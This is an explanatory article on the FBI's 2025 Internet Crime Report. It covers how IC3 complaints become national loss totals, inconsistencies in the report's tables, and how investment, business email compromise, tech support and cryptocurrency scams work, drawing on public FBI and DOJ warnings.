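# The FBI's 2025 Internet Crime Report: $20.9 billion in reported losses, one million complaints and the role of AI

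## What the FBI reported in April 2026

The Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), an office of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), takes reports of internet crime from the public and publishes the totals once a year. On April 6, 2026, the FBI announced that IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. IC3 had never before received a million complaints in a year, and reported losses had never before passed $20 billion.

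The totals in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* are based on complaints people submitted to the FBI, not on a national survey, so they leave out crimes that nobody reported. A complaint can describe anything from the loss of a family's savings to a suspicious email that cost nobody any money.

### What IC3 is and what it does with a complaint

IC3 opened in May 2000 as the Internet Fraud Complaint Center, a partnership between the FBI and the National White Collar Crime Center, a nonprofit that trains police. "Fraud" soon proved too narrow a name. People were also reporting hacking, theft of trade secrets and online extortion, and a single case often belonged under several of these headings, so the office took its present name in late 2003. (IC3's *About Us* page gives October as the month of the change; an IC3 press notice from 2007 gives December.)

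IC3 received its millionth complaint on June 11, 2007, seven years after it opened, according to its 2007 notice, *The Internet Crime Complaint Center Hits 1 Million!* In 2025 alone, it received slightly more than one million. The FBI puts the total since 2000 at over 10 million, so roughly one in ten of all complaints dates from 2025.

IC3's *Frequently Asked Questions* page invites complaints from anyone who believes a "cyber-enabled crime" has affected them, including citizens of other countries, and from people filing on someone else's behalf. IC3 defines the term broadly, as any illegal activity that uses cyber-related means. It includes telephone scams because almost all calls now use internet technology. On its home page, IC3 asks people to file even if they are unsure whether their case qualifies.

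Filers use an online form to report who the victim is, what happened, how much money was sent and where, and whatever the victim knows about the criminal. IC3 does not accept attachments or collect evidence. Filers confirm that their information is correct to the best of their knowledge, and they can be fined or imprisoned for knowingly giving false information. Each loss in the national total therefore starts as a figure reported by the filer, though IC3's analysts may later adjust it.

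IC3 analysts read the complaints and pass them to law enforcement and partner agencies, which decide whether to pursue them. IC3 does not investigate cases itself, and people who file usually hear nothing more. According to its brochure, analysts also group related complaints into a single referral, which gives police a stronger case than any one victim could. They alert banks to fraudulent transfers, sometimes early enough to freeze the money, and they look for new kinds of scam and publish warnings about them.

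A December 2025 case shows why grouping complaints matters. Indian police, working with the FBI, broke up a network based in Noida, near New Delhi, that had posed as technical support staff and US government agencies. They arrested six people, whom the FBI accuses of defrauding more than 600 Americans. Together, the complaints to IC3 linked the network to more than $48.7 million in losses, which the FBI says encouraged the Indian authorities to pursue it.

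The annual report is a by-product of this work. The FBI says it publishes the report to raise public awareness and prevent crime, and it tells readers that the results depend on the quality of what the public submits. The report is therefore partly an appeal for more complaints. This is a sensible goal for a police agency, but it makes the statistics harder to interpret, because a successful appeal raises the totals even if crime stays flat.

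### The headline figures

Reported losses rose 26%, from $16.6 billion in 2024 to $20.877 billion in 2025. Complaints rose 17% from the 2024 total of 859,532 given in Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. Part of that increase was a recovery, because complaints, unlike losses, had fallen in 2024. The 2023 total was 880,418, a record at the time, according to heise online's *US Americans lose almost 21 billion US dollars to cybercrime in 2025*.

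Losses grew faster than complaints, so the average loss also rose. The FBI puts it at $20,699 for 2025, which is total losses divided by all complaints, including those with no loss. The same division for 2024 (a calculation, not an FBI figure) gives about $19,300. Most of the 26% rise in losses therefore came from more complaints, and the rest from a higher average loss.

The FBI also writes that IC3 now averages "almost 3,000 complaints per day", a phrase that many news reports repeated. The exact average is 2,763.

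### Fraud and attacks on computers

The FBI divides cybercrime into two chapters. One covers cyber-enabled fraud, in which criminals use the internet or a phone to deceive people into handing over money or information. The other covers what the FBI calls "cyber threats", which are attacks on the machines and accounts themselves. The best-known example is ransomware, software that locks an organization out of its own systems until it pays.

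Cyber-enabled fraud made up 45% of all complaints in 2025 and almost 85% of all losses. The FBI counted 452,868 such complaints, with losses of $17.697 billion.

The FBI's tables list 26 crime types, and the losses from 16 of them add up to its fraud total, to the dollar (again a calculation, not an FBI statement). Investment fraud is the largest of the 16, followed by business email compromise, in which criminals hijack or imitate a business account to redirect payments. The 16 also include extortion and identity theft, which the word "fraud" might not suggest. Another five types make up the chapter on cyber threats: data breaches, ransomware, malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and SIM swaps, in which a criminal takes over a victim's phone number.

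| Group | Complaints | Reported losses | Share of all losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-enabled fraud (16 crime types) | 452,868 | $17.70 billion | 85% |
| Cyber threats (5 crime types) | 10,153 | $0.52 billion | 2.5% |
| Remaining 5 crime types | 305,431 | $2.08 billion | 10% |

The FBI reported the figures in the first row, and the other two rows are sums from its tables. About 240,000 more complaints, with about $0.6 billion in losses, are not listed under any crime type.

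The third row includes phishing and spoofing, the most common complaint, in which criminals pose as a legitimate company to obtain passwords or financial details. Most people would call that fraud, but moving it into the first row would raise fraud's share of losses by only about one percentage point.

A more serious problem is that the second row is too low. The FBI's figure for ransomware losses, $32 million, leaves out lost business, time, wages and equipment, as well as the cost of hiring outside help. Some victims also report no loss figure, and the FBI calls the total "artificially low". A hospital that shuts down for a week and pays no ransom may add nothing to it. The fraud figure also includes some hacking, because business email compromise can begin with someone breaking into an email account. The 85% fairly describes where the reported money went, but it is a poor guide to how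 much harm each kind of crime does.

FBI officials evidently see it that way too. Matishak writes in *Cyber fraud surges to $17.6 billion in losses* that when officials briefed reporters on the report, Taushiana Bright, a section chief in the bureau's Cyber Division, spoke about ransomware attacks on hospitals, schools and city governments. Ransomware made up less than 0.2% of the losses in the report.

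### The release

The FBI released the report on Monday, April 6. Matishak, Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare remains top cybercrime target*, the law firm Alston & Bird and Infosecurity Magazine all give that date. CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* gives the release day as Tuesday, which would be April 7, but that probably reflects when much of the coverage appeared.

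The FBI put cryptocurrency and AI first in its press release. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion, more than half of all reported losses. AI-related complaints, which include any complaint containing a reference to AI, accounted for $893 million, or about 4%. The AI figures were newsworthy because IC3 had never published a count of such complaints before. According to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026), the FBI also listed phishing and spoofing, extortion, and investment schemes in the release as the most frequent complaints.

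Jose A. Perez, whom CyberScoop identifies as operations director for the FBI's criminal and cyber branch, wrote the report's introduction. Perez attributes the losses above all to investment fraud, followed by business email compromise and tech support scams. The only success Perez singles out is Operation Level Up, in which agents warn people who are in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment scam. Perez mentions AI once, near the end, as an example of the "emerging technologies" that will shape future crime, and gives no figure for it. The report's chapter on AI begins on page 39.

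Perez also promises that the FBI will reinforce "the recent Executive Order targeting cybercrime, fraud, and foreign scam centers". President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14390, *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens* (2026), on March 6, 2026, a month before the report came out. The order gave five cabinet members 60 days to review the government's tools against international criminal groups and 120 days to submit a plan that names the groups behind scam centers and proposes ways to dismantle them. It also directs the attorney general to prioritize fraud prosecutions and recommend a program for returning seized money to victims. The secretary of state is to press foreign governments to act, with sanctions, visa restrictions or cuts in aid for those that tolerate the scams.

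### How others used the figures

News organizations mostly chose the number that suited their readers. *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), from the San Francisco Bay Area television station KTVU, led with the $893 million. Becker's, which writes for hospital managers, led with the 642 ransomware attacks and data breaches in health care, more than in any other critical sector. Mark Hays of Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group, blamed cryptocurrency for "a golden age of online financial fraud" and put total losses at $22 billion, about $1 billion too high.

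A more common mistake was to count each complaint as a person, as Tom's Hardware did in its headline *$21 billion stolen from more than 1 million Americans due to cybercrime*. Many complaints involve no theft, and some people file more than once, partly because IC3 tells anyone with new information to submit a new complaint. The victims also aren't all American. People in more than 200 countries filed complaints in 2025, and they account for almost $1.6 billion of the losses. CyberScoop was more careful and noted that an unknown number of victims never report anything.

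In August 2026, Trump signed a memorandum allowing federal law enforcement to run cyber operations against foreign criminal groups with help from private companies. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), puts the 2025 losses of "American consumers" at more than $20.8 billion. This figure is IC3's total, which also includes losses by businesses and people abroad.

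The comparison with March is more misleading. The White House's fact sheet for the executive order, *President Donald J. Trump Combats Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes* (2026), gives the corresponding figure for 2024 as $12.5 billion, but IC3's total for that year was $16.6 billion. The lower number appears to come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, which keeps a separate count of fraud reports. A July report by the House Financial Services Committee (2026) puts the FTC's figure for 2025 at $15.9 billion, up 28% on the year before, which implies about $12.4 billion for 2024. Comparing the two White House fact sheets would suggest that losses rose by two-thirds in a year. IC3's own figures show a rise of 26%, and the FTC's show 28%.

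At least one congressional committee, then, used the FTC's count as its measure of the problem. By the fall, another figure was circulating. *Americans Lost Nearly $18 Billion Last Year to Cyberscams* (Schneid, 2026) reported on a congressional investigation that found gaps in the government's efforts to help victims recover their money. The headline figure is close to the FBI's $17.7 billion for cyber-enabled fraud alone.

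## How complaints become a national total

The $20.877 billion starts as numbers that people type into a web form. The case of an invented victim, Ruth, shows what happens to those numbers. She is 63 and lives in Ohio. A man she met on a dating app talked her into investing in cryptocurrency, and over four months she made twelve transfers, totaling $80,000, to a trading site he recommended. The site showed her a balance of $200,000. When she tried to withdraw it, the people behind the site demanded taxes and fees, then vanished. Ruth suspects the man's photos came from an AI image generator.

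### What Ruth enters

IC3's form has seven steps, and the third matters most for the statistics. In that step, Ruth must say whether she sent or lost any money and, if she did, enter her total loss in US dollars. In *Report Fraud to the FBI* (2026), a guide to the form, the US Department of Justice (DOJ) tells filers that they can leave the rest of the step blank. IC3 can therefore record a loss without details of any dated payment.

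Ruth has to decide how much to report as her loss. She sent $80,000, but until last week she thought she owned $200,000, and the DOJ guide doesn't specify which figure to use. She also has twelve transfers to report, and the form has room for ten. DOJ suggests describing the extra ones in a text box or filing a second complaint.

The text box holds 3,500 characters. DOJ discourages long accounts of the scam because it considers payment details and the scammer's contact information more useful. Ruth doesn't have to name the crime, since IC3's analysts do that.

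### What analysts add

The FBI sets out its counting rules in Appendices B and C of the 2025 report. Analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and give them a crime type and an "adjusted loss". On its FAQ page, IC3 says it will review every complaint. The two statements don't quite match, and the report's wording seems more plausible because IC3 receives an average of 2,763 complaints a day.

The adjusted loss goes into the national total. The FBI doesn't define the adjustment or disclose how often analysts change a victim's number, or by how much. If Ruth entered a loss of $200,000 but listed transfers totaling only $80,000, an analyst could see that she had sent less than she claimed. If she listed no transfers, the analyst would have little to check her figure against.

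Appendix C mentions two corrections. In one, the FBI converts foreign amounts to dollars "when possible". If a victim in Japan typed three million yen into the dollar box and nobody noticed, the total would rise by $3 million instead of about $20,000.

The other correction is for duplicates. Suppose Ruth files a second complaint with IC3 for her last two transfers and enters $80,000 as her total again. The FBI says it removes duplicate losses "as much as possible", so her losses should still come to $80,000. It doesn't say that it removes duplicate complaints from the count, so both of hers are probably counted.

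The corresponding appendix of the FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report* does not include that sentence about duplicate losses. Either IC3 started removing duplicates in 2025, or it was already removing them but hadn't mentioned it. If the practice is new, losses grew slightly faster from 2024 to 2025 than the published totals suggest.

Some duplicates are hard to catch. In a recovery scam, criminals posing as lawyers or officials charge a victim for help in getting stolen money back. The FBI counted 10,516 such complaints involving cryptocurrency in 2025, with losses of $1.4 billion, and it warns that the losses may include money from the earlier scam. The average is about $133,000 per complaint (a calculation, not an FBI figure), which is a lot to pay in recovery fees, so much of the $1.4 billion probably comes from earlier scams. If Ruth reported losing $80,000, then paid a fake law firm $5,000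 and filed a second complaint for $85,000, an analyst would have to connect the two complaints to avoid counting the $80,000 twice.

### One crime type, several descriptors

Each complaint gets only one crime type, and Ruth's fits two. The FBI defines confidence or romance fraud as tricking someone who believes they are in a relationship into sending money. It defines investment fraud as using false information to induce people to invest. The appendix has no rule for choosing between them. If the analyst picks investment, Ruth's $80,000 is counted in the investment fraud total and left out of the romance fraud total.

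Judging by the published figures, this boundary appears blurry in practice. The FBI classified $395 million of cryptocurrency losses in 2025 as confidence and romance fraud. Some of those victims may simply have sent cryptocurrency to a supposed lover, but others were probably in Ruth's position.

Descriptors are tags that IC3 adds, in addition to the crime type, to record the medium or tool involved. There were three in 2025: cryptocurrency, AI related, and crimes against children. A complaint can have more than one. Ruth's would get the cryptocurrency tag, and the AI tag if she mentions her suspicion about the photos.

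Her $80,000 would then appear in the figures for investment fraud, cryptocurrency and AI, but only once in the national total. Adding losses for descriptors to losses for crime types therefore counts some money more than once. The published figures for both add up to $32.6 billion, over 50% more than IC3's total of $20.9 billion. Investment fraud ($8.6 billion) and cryptocurrency ($11.4 billion) together account for $12.7 billion rather than $20 billion, because $7.3 billion belongs to both.

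The categories also change. "Crimes against children" was a crime type in 2024, with 4,472 complaints. In 2025 it became a descriptor, with 7,239 complaints, which are counted under other crime types. Charity fraud became a separate crime type that year.

### Complaints without a crime type

The 26 published crime types cover 768,452 complaints. The remaining 240,000 or so are about 24% of the 2025 total, the same share as in 2024, based on calculations from the FBI's tables. These aren't miscellaneous crimes, because the FBI counts those under a separate type called "Other", which has 20,031 complaints.

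The FBI doesn't explain the gap. Complaints without a type average about $2,400 in losses, compared with $26,400 for the rest. A guess consistent with these figures is that many complaints without a type are reports of suspicious messages, or are too vague to classify, and that analysts spend their time on cases where money has moved.

The gap hardly affects the loss figures, since less than 3% of losses have no crime type. It affects complaint counts more. Phishing and spoofing make up 19% of all complaints but 25% of those with a crime type, and headlines could use either figure.

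The FBI also says that analysts can add a descriptor only after selecting a crime type, so every cryptocurrency complaint should have a crime type. Yet the FBI's table of cryptocurrency complaints by crime type adds up to 164,225, about 17,000 fewer than the 181,565 it reports overall. Either IC3 uses crime types that it doesn't publish, or it doesn't always follow its own rule.

### People, ages and places

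Repeat filers like Ruth push the number of complaints above the number of victims, but a single complaint can also cover many victims. A hospital that reports a data breach files one complaint, even if the thieves took the records of 50,000 patients.

It isn't always clear whose details the FBI is counting. On its FAQ page, IC3 describes the complainant as the person affected by the crime, but in Appendix C the FBI describes the complainant as the person who files. These can be two people of different ages, as when a daughter files for her elderly mother.

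Complainants don't have to give their age. The FBI's six age groups add up to 789,768 complaints, so about 22% of complaints, with roughly $4.1 billion in losses, have no age range. People aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion in losses, which is 37% of all losses, or 46% of losses with a known age.

The FBI's figures for people over 60 include some company losses, because they count business email compromise complaints that an older person filed for an employer. If a 62-year-old bookkeeper reports that criminals diverted a $500,000 payment from the firm, the amount is included in the losses of people over 60. Business email compromise accounted for $568 million of that group's losses in 2025, and the FBI doesn't separate personal losses from business ones.

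Filers also report their own locations, and some are plainly wrong. The 2025 table of states and territories includes 211 complaints from the US Minor Outlying Islands, which are Pacific and Caribbean islands with no permanent residents. Guam, with over 150,000 residents, had fewer complaints. Most of the 211 filers probably selected the wrong location from a menu.

### The average loss

The FBI's average loss of $20,699 is per complaint, including complaints that reported no loss. The FBI's average for 2024, calculated the same way, was $19,372. (The figure of about $19,300 given earlier was calculated from the rounded total of $16.6 billion.) The FBI also reported that only 256,256 of the 2024 complaints, or 30%, involved an actual loss. Dividing the total by those complaints alone gives an average of about $65,000, more than three times as high.

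Several news organizations confused the average loss per complaint with the average among complaints that reported a loss. Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025) gave the number of complaints with a loss and, in the next sentence, said that the average victim lost $19,372. CBS News also applied the average of more than $19,000 to the quarter million complaints that reported a loss. If those 256,256 complaints had averaged $19,372, losses would have totaled about $5 billion, less than a third of the $16.6 billion reported. CyberScoop correctly described the figure as an average per complaint.

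The FBI did not publish the number of complaints with a loss for 2025, so nobody outside the bureau can repeat the calculation. If the share of complaints with a loss were still 30%, the mean loss among them would be about $69,000, but this figure is an illustration, not an estimate.

Duplicate complaints lower the average further. IC3 removes Ruth's repeated loss but keeps both her complaints, so they average $40,000.

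Even a correct mean would be a poor guide to what a typical victim loses, because a few very large losses can raise it sharply. A median would help, but the FBI doesn't publish one. Average losses also vary by type of crime, from about $1,100 per complaint for phishing and spoofing to $123,000 for business email compromise.

The FBI seems to have changed how it calculates the average loss for people over 60. It put the average at $83,000 in 2024 and $38,500 in 2025, which looks like a fall of more than half. The 2025 figure is total losses divided by all complaints from that age group. The same division for 2024 gives about $33,200, so the average rose by 16%. The $83,000 was probably an average among those who had lost money, although the FBI didn't label it that way.

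| Average loss | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All complaints | $19,372 | $20,699 |
| Only complaints with a loss | about $65,000 (computed) | not available |
| People over 60, all their complaints | about $33,200 (computed) | $38,500 |
| People over 60, as the FBI printed it | $83,000 | $38,500 |

### Did Americans lose $21 billion?

The $20.9 billion total for 2025 includes almost $1.6 billion from complaints filed abroad, which leaves about $19.3 billion for the United States. The FBI therefore slightly overstated American losses when it announced that cyber-enabled crimes "defrauded Americans of nearly $21 billion", a phrase that HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* repeated.

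The state tables give a slightly lower total of $18.9 billion across all states and territories, so roughly $0.35 billion belongs neither to a state nor to the foreign total. Much of this probably comes from people in the US who didn't name their state, since DOJ lists country but not state among the form's required fields. Either way, "about $19 billion" is a fair figure for losses in the US, as long as readers understand that it includes businesses and noncitizen residents and leaves out Americans who filed from abroad.

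The number of foreign complaints is unstable. The FBI listed 102,692 complaints from the United Kingdom in 2024, almost 12% of all complaints to IC3, but only 4,106 in 2025. It gives no reason for the drop. British victims may have filed far fewer complaints, or IC3 may have changed how it records location. (SecurityWeek's *FBI: Cybercrime Losses Surpassed $16.6 Billion in 2024* mistakenly gave the 2024 UK figure as the number of complaints from the US.) If all the complaints listed under the UK did come from there, US complaints grew much faster than the total. Complaints that named a US state or territory rose 32%, from about 696,000 to 920,000.

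### Why ransomware losses look so small

IC3 received 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, with losses of $32 million. The average of about $9,000 per complaint seems too low for attacks that shut down hospitals and factories.

Reported ransomware losses are low in large part because the FBI leaves out costs such as lost business and repairs. The total consists mainly of ransom payments, and only those whose amounts victims disclose.

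Attacks that companies report by calling their local FBI field office instead of using the website aren't counted in the losses or in the number of complaints. With a total this low, counting one more ransom of $10 million would have raised the year's figure by almost a third.

Data breaches hit similar organizations to ransomware, but their reported losses average about $110,000 per complaint, twelve times as much. The FBI lists costs excluded from its ransomware figure but gives no such list for data breaches. A stolen database is unlikely to do twelve times as much damage, on average, as an attack that stops a company from working, so the difference in accounting is a more plausible explanation for much of the gap.

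### Tables that disagree

Crime types and losses can change as investigations proceed, and the FBI describes its statistics as an assessment at one point in time. For example, one pair of tables on people over 60 in the 2025 report lists 349 complaints about threats of violence and 21,333 about tech support scams. Another pair lists 348 and 21,334, with $149,200 in losses shifted from threats of violence to tech support scams. Presumably, someone reclassified one complaint while the FBI was preparing the report.

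However, the FBI doesn't seem to include revisions in its comparisons between years. In the main crime-type tables of the 2025 report, every figure for 2024 is identical to the one printed a year earlier, so the tables don't show any corrections analysts may have made to 2024 complaints since then.

Other discrepancies involve more money. In its chapter on cryptocurrency, the FBI reports that people over 60 lost $4.43 billion in cryptocurrency cases, based on 44,555 complaints. In its chapter on elder fraud, it gives $4.35 billion for the same losses, based on 42,271 complaints. The FBI doesn't explain the difference of $85 million, or about 2%. It also gives two totals for cryptocurrency investment fraud, $7.23 billion and $7.28 billion, for the same 61,559 complaints.

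The FBI reports $546 million in cryptocurrency losses for Oregon but only $193 million in losses from all internet crime there, a total that should include cryptocurrency. The two figures can't both be right. The cryptocurrency figure is probably wrong, because South Carolina had one more cryptocurrency complaint than Oregon and losses of $119 million.

In the 2024 report, twelve entries in the table of cryptocurrency losses by crime type are identical, to the dollar, to entries in the table of losses among people over 60. In eleven of the twelve cases, the matching entries are for different crimes. As a result, the FBI reported $28.5 million in cryptocurrency losses from SIM swaps, more than the $26 million it reported in total losses from SIM swaps. Someone appears to have pasted a block of cells into the wrong table.

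These errors are far too small to change the national total. But they affect the breakdowns by age, state and payment method, where a difference of 2% or 3% between two groups may be due only to such an error.

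## Which crimes and which victims make up the $20.9 billion

Investment fraud, business email compromise (BEC) and tech support fraud account for two-thirds of all reported losses but only 14% of complaints. Phishing is the most frequently reported crime but accounts for about 1% of losses.

### The costliest crimes and the most common ones

The complaint counts and losses below come from the FBI. The averages are calculations, and they include complaints with no loss.

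| Crime type | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Tech and customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Personal data breach | 67,456 | $1.31 billion | $19,500 |
| Confidence and romance | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
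| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122 million | $1,400 |

The first six rows make up 81% of all losses, and investment fraud alone makes up 41%. Investment scams also rank first in the Federal Trade Commission's separate count, at $7.9 billion in 2025, according to AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans.

Phishing losses are low partly because phishing is often only the first step in a crime. If a bookkeeper gives away an email password and a criminal uses it to divert a payment, an analyst would probably classify the complaint as business email compromise. The phishing category then contains the messages that caused no loss and some smaller thefts.

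Extortion was the second most common complaint, but the sums involved are small. IC3 received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion, in which criminals threaten to share sexual images unless the victim pays or sends more images. About half of those who gave their age were under 30. Victims under 20 reported an average loss of $115, though that figure doesn't measure the harm the threats did.

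Personal data breaches account for $1.31 billion of the reported losses. Complaints that mention cryptocurrency make up only a fifth of the complaints in this category but $939 million of its losses. Since a leaked password costs its owner nothing until someone uses it, the most likely explanation is that thieves used stolen login details to empty people's cryptocurrency accounts. The FBI's definition of a personal data breach covers this because it includes the unauthorized use of someone's confidential data.

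### Cryptocurrency investment fraud

Ruth, the invented victim from the previous section, fell for cryptocurrency investment fraud, the costliest scam in the report. The FBI attributes about $7.2 billion to it, more than a third of all reported losses. Scammers call it "pig butchering" because they fatten up the victim first.

The FBI's *Investment Fraud* page describes how scammers draw victims in. A scammer contacts strangers through a dating profile, a social media message or a text that seems meant for someone else. Over the following weeks, the scammer flatters the victim, sends selfies and invents a life that resembles the victim's own. If the victim is getting divorced, the scammer may claim to be getting divorced too. The scammer may promise to meet, but always cancels. The scammer brings up investing only after winning the victim's trust, often with a story about a relative who is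 an expert.

The scammer first tells the victim to open an account at a reputable cryptocurrency exchange, transfer money there from a bank and convert it into a currency such as Bitcoin or Tether. To the bank, this looks like a customer buying cryptocurrency. The victim then sends the cryptocurrency to a fake investment website that the scammer recommends, which displays an invented balance.

Scammers often let victims withdraw their deposit and some earnings early on, which costs little and makes the site look genuine. They may also offer loans, or pretend to add their own money to help the victim reach a target. Last, they demand taxes and fees, as happened to Ruth. According to the FBI, victims often pay more at this point than they had previously deposited.

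In 2025, the FBI's Operation Level Up notified 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them were unaware of the scam. If these victims are typical, most victims don't realize what is happening until late in the scam.

Banks sometimes refuse suspicious transfers, so scammers also send couriers to collect cash. According to the FBI's *Scammers Use Couriers to Collect Cash in Cryptocurrency Investment Scams* (June 2026), the scammer tells the victim that the platform has "flagged" the account and that someone will have to collect cash in person. The scammer gives the victim the serial number of a dollar bill. A courier comes to the victim's home, shows that bill as proof of identity and takes the cash. The balance on the fake platform then goes up, as though the victim had made a normal deposit.

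### The scam compounds

The FBI says organized criminal groups in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, using victims of human trafficking as their workforce. A single scammer would struggle to keep up relationships with dozens of targets for months.

The Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* (2026) describes how scam centers recruit workers. Criminal groups advertise well-paid technical jobs in Thailand. When applicants arrive, the groups take their identity documents and move them to compounds, many in Cambodia or along Burma's border with Thailand. The groups then force them to defraud people in the United States and elsewhere. Public reports from the compounds describe beatings, electrocutions and murders.

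One of these compounds, Shunda, operated in Min Let Pan, Burma, from at least January 2025 until about November, when an armed group, the Karen National Liberation Army, seized it. FBI agents in Thailand examined thousands of phones and hard drives from the compound and interviewed former workers. US prosecutors have since charged two Chinese nationals, Huang Xingshan and Jiang Wen Jie, with wire fraud conspiracy. They allege that Huang was a senior manager who took part in physically punishing workers, and that Jiang led a team that targeted Americans. One member of the team took more than $3 million from a single victim, which the organization celebrated as a model of success.

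The compounds run impersonation scams as well as investment fraud. The Department of Justice also seized a Telegram channel with more than 6,000 followers that advertised jobs in Cambodia for people with "American" accents who could work during US daytime hours. Recruits ended up in a compound where they had to pose as bank employees and New York police detectives. IC3 would probably classify losses from these scams as government impersonation or tech support fraud.

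IC3's figures can't show how much of the $7.2 billion went to compounds like these, because victims know scammers by a false name and a phone number and usually don't know where they are. The FBI's view that Southeast Asian groups dominate presumably comes from investigations such as the one at Shunda, which provide strong evidence but don't measure those groups' share of the losses.

The Department of Justice also wrongly states that investment scams became "the most commonly reported crime type in 2023". They caused the largest losses that year, but IC3 received more than seven times as many complaints about phishing as about investment scams.

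### Business email compromise

In BEC, the victim usually means to make a payment but sends it to the wrong account. The scammer doesn't need to spend a long time building trust, because it already exists between a company and its supplier, or an employee and a manager.

The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) describes the usual method. A criminal gets into a real email account, by hacking it or tricking someone into giving up the password, and uses it to arrange an unauthorized transfer. The fraud can be hard to spot because the request may come from the correct address and concern a bill the company really owes, with only the bank details changed.

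Criminals can also imitate an account instead of breaking into it. FedPayments Improvement, a Federal Reserve website about payments, notes that they can easily find out who in a company can authorize a transfer. It cites a 2025 report on the most common BEC tactics, in which impersonating outside parties (63%) and vendors (60%) ranked above impersonating senior executives (49%). Fake invoices are apparently more common than the better-known fake emails from the chief executive.

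Individuals can lose money this way too, especially when buying a home. In March 2025, an older person in Missouri who was about to close on a property received an email, supposedly from the title company, with instructions for wiring more than $1.3 million. The FBI got the receiving account frozen and found that other victims had also sent money to it. The account's owner was also a victim, whom scammers had told to forward $1 million to Hong Kong. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account.

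Losses from business email compromise average $123,000 per complaint. On its page *Business Email Compromise (BEC)*, the FBI recommends confirming any change of bank details through a second channel. Calling the supplier on a number the company already had would expose many of these scams.

### Tech support fraud

Tech support scammers make people fear for money they already have. The fullest account is the FBI's 2023 warning *"Phantom Hacker" Scams Target Senior Citizens*, which describes a version of the scam with three impostors.

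The scam begins with a call, a message or a pop-up telling the victim to phone a number for help. The person who answers claims to work for a well-known company and has the victim install software that gives the scammer control of the computer. The scammer pretends to scan for viruses, then asks the victim to open their bank and investment accounts and look for unauthorized charges. The scammer is actually looking for the account with the most money.

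Next, a caller claiming to be from the victim's bank says that a foreign hacker has gained access and that the money must move to a "safe" account, perhaps at the Federal Reserve. The scammer insists on secrecy, and the victim sends the money by wire, in cash or as cryptocurrency, sometimes in several payments over months. If the victim has doubts, a third impostor may write on what looks like government letterhead.

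A complaint about this scam could go under either tech support or government impersonation. The FBI discusses the two together as call center fraud, which accounted for more than 80,000 complaints and $2.9 billion in losses in 2025. Its enforcement against call centers has focused on India, where joint operations with Indian police led to about 175 arrests that year. The Telegram case suggests that Cambodian compounds now run similar scams.

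Some of the largest individual losses in the report come from a scam variant in which couriers collect gold from victims, who apparently convert much of their savings to buy it. About 725 complaints described these scams, with total losses of $311.8 million, an average of roughly $430,000 each.

Among complainants who gave their age in 2025, people over 60 filed 43% of the complaints about tech/customer support and government impersonation scams and reported 59% of the losses. These shares don't quite support the claim on the FBI's *Tech/Customer Support and Government Impersonation* page that call centers "overwhelmingly target older adults". But IC3 can't count the people who hung up, so scammers may well call older people more often than these percentages suggest.

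### Cryptocurrency across crime types

IC3 tagged 181,565 complaints with its cryptocurrency descriptor in 2025. They accounted for 18% of all complaints and $11.37 billion in losses, or 54% of the total. Almost two-thirds of that money was lost to investment fraud, and the rest was spread across every other crime type. The table lists seven crime types, with shares calculated from the FBI's figures.

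| Crime type | Losses in complaints that mention cryptocurrency | Share of all losses for that crime |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $7.28 billion | 84% |
| Tech and customer support | $1.23 billion | 57% |
| Personal data breach | $939 million | 71% |
| Confidence and romance | $395 million | 42% |
| Employment | $288 million | 79% |
| Government impersonation | $281 million | 35% |
| Business email compromise | $84 million | 3% |

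The $11.37 billion includes all losses from any complaint with "some reference to virtual currency", whether or not the victim lost cryptocurrency. Suppose a man believes he is investing in Bitcoin, wires $50,000 to the scammer's bank account and gives a courier another $30,000 in cash. The total would include his whole $80,000, even though he never owned any cryptocurrency.

Complaints that mention cryptocurrency have an average loss of $62,604, compared with about $11,500 for those that don't. Much of that gap exists because investment fraud is so costly and usually involves cryptocurrency. Within investment fraud, the average loss is nearly the same whether a complaint mentions cryptocurrency (about $118,000) or not (about $120,000).

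So investment scammers can take just as much from a victim without cryptocurrency, but they seem to reach fewer victims that way, since more than five in six investment complaints mention it. The figures don't show whether this is because cryptocurrency makes the scam easier to run on a large scale or because it is what people currently hope to get rich from. In tech support fraud, however, the average loss is about $71,000 with cryptocurrency and $30,000 without.

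### How victims paid

The FBI also charted the payment methods that victims reported for six kinds of fraud. One method accounted for 86% of transactions in BEC, and a different one accounted for 72% in investment fraud. The charts distinguish the methods only by color, which has caused at least one serious mistake.

Only 1,526 of the 24,768 BEC complaints (6%) mention cryptocurrency, and they account for 3% of the losses. *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*, by the law firm Adams and Reese, therefore can't be right in telling banks and payment companies that 86% of BEC transactions involved cryptocurrency, which it calls "a fundamental evolution in the BEC threat". The 86% must refer to wire transfers and ACH, the network that US banks use for electronic payments such as payroll. *FBI Cybercrime Report Reveals $20.8 Billion Lost in 2025*, by Morris, also describes wire transfers as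 central to BEC.

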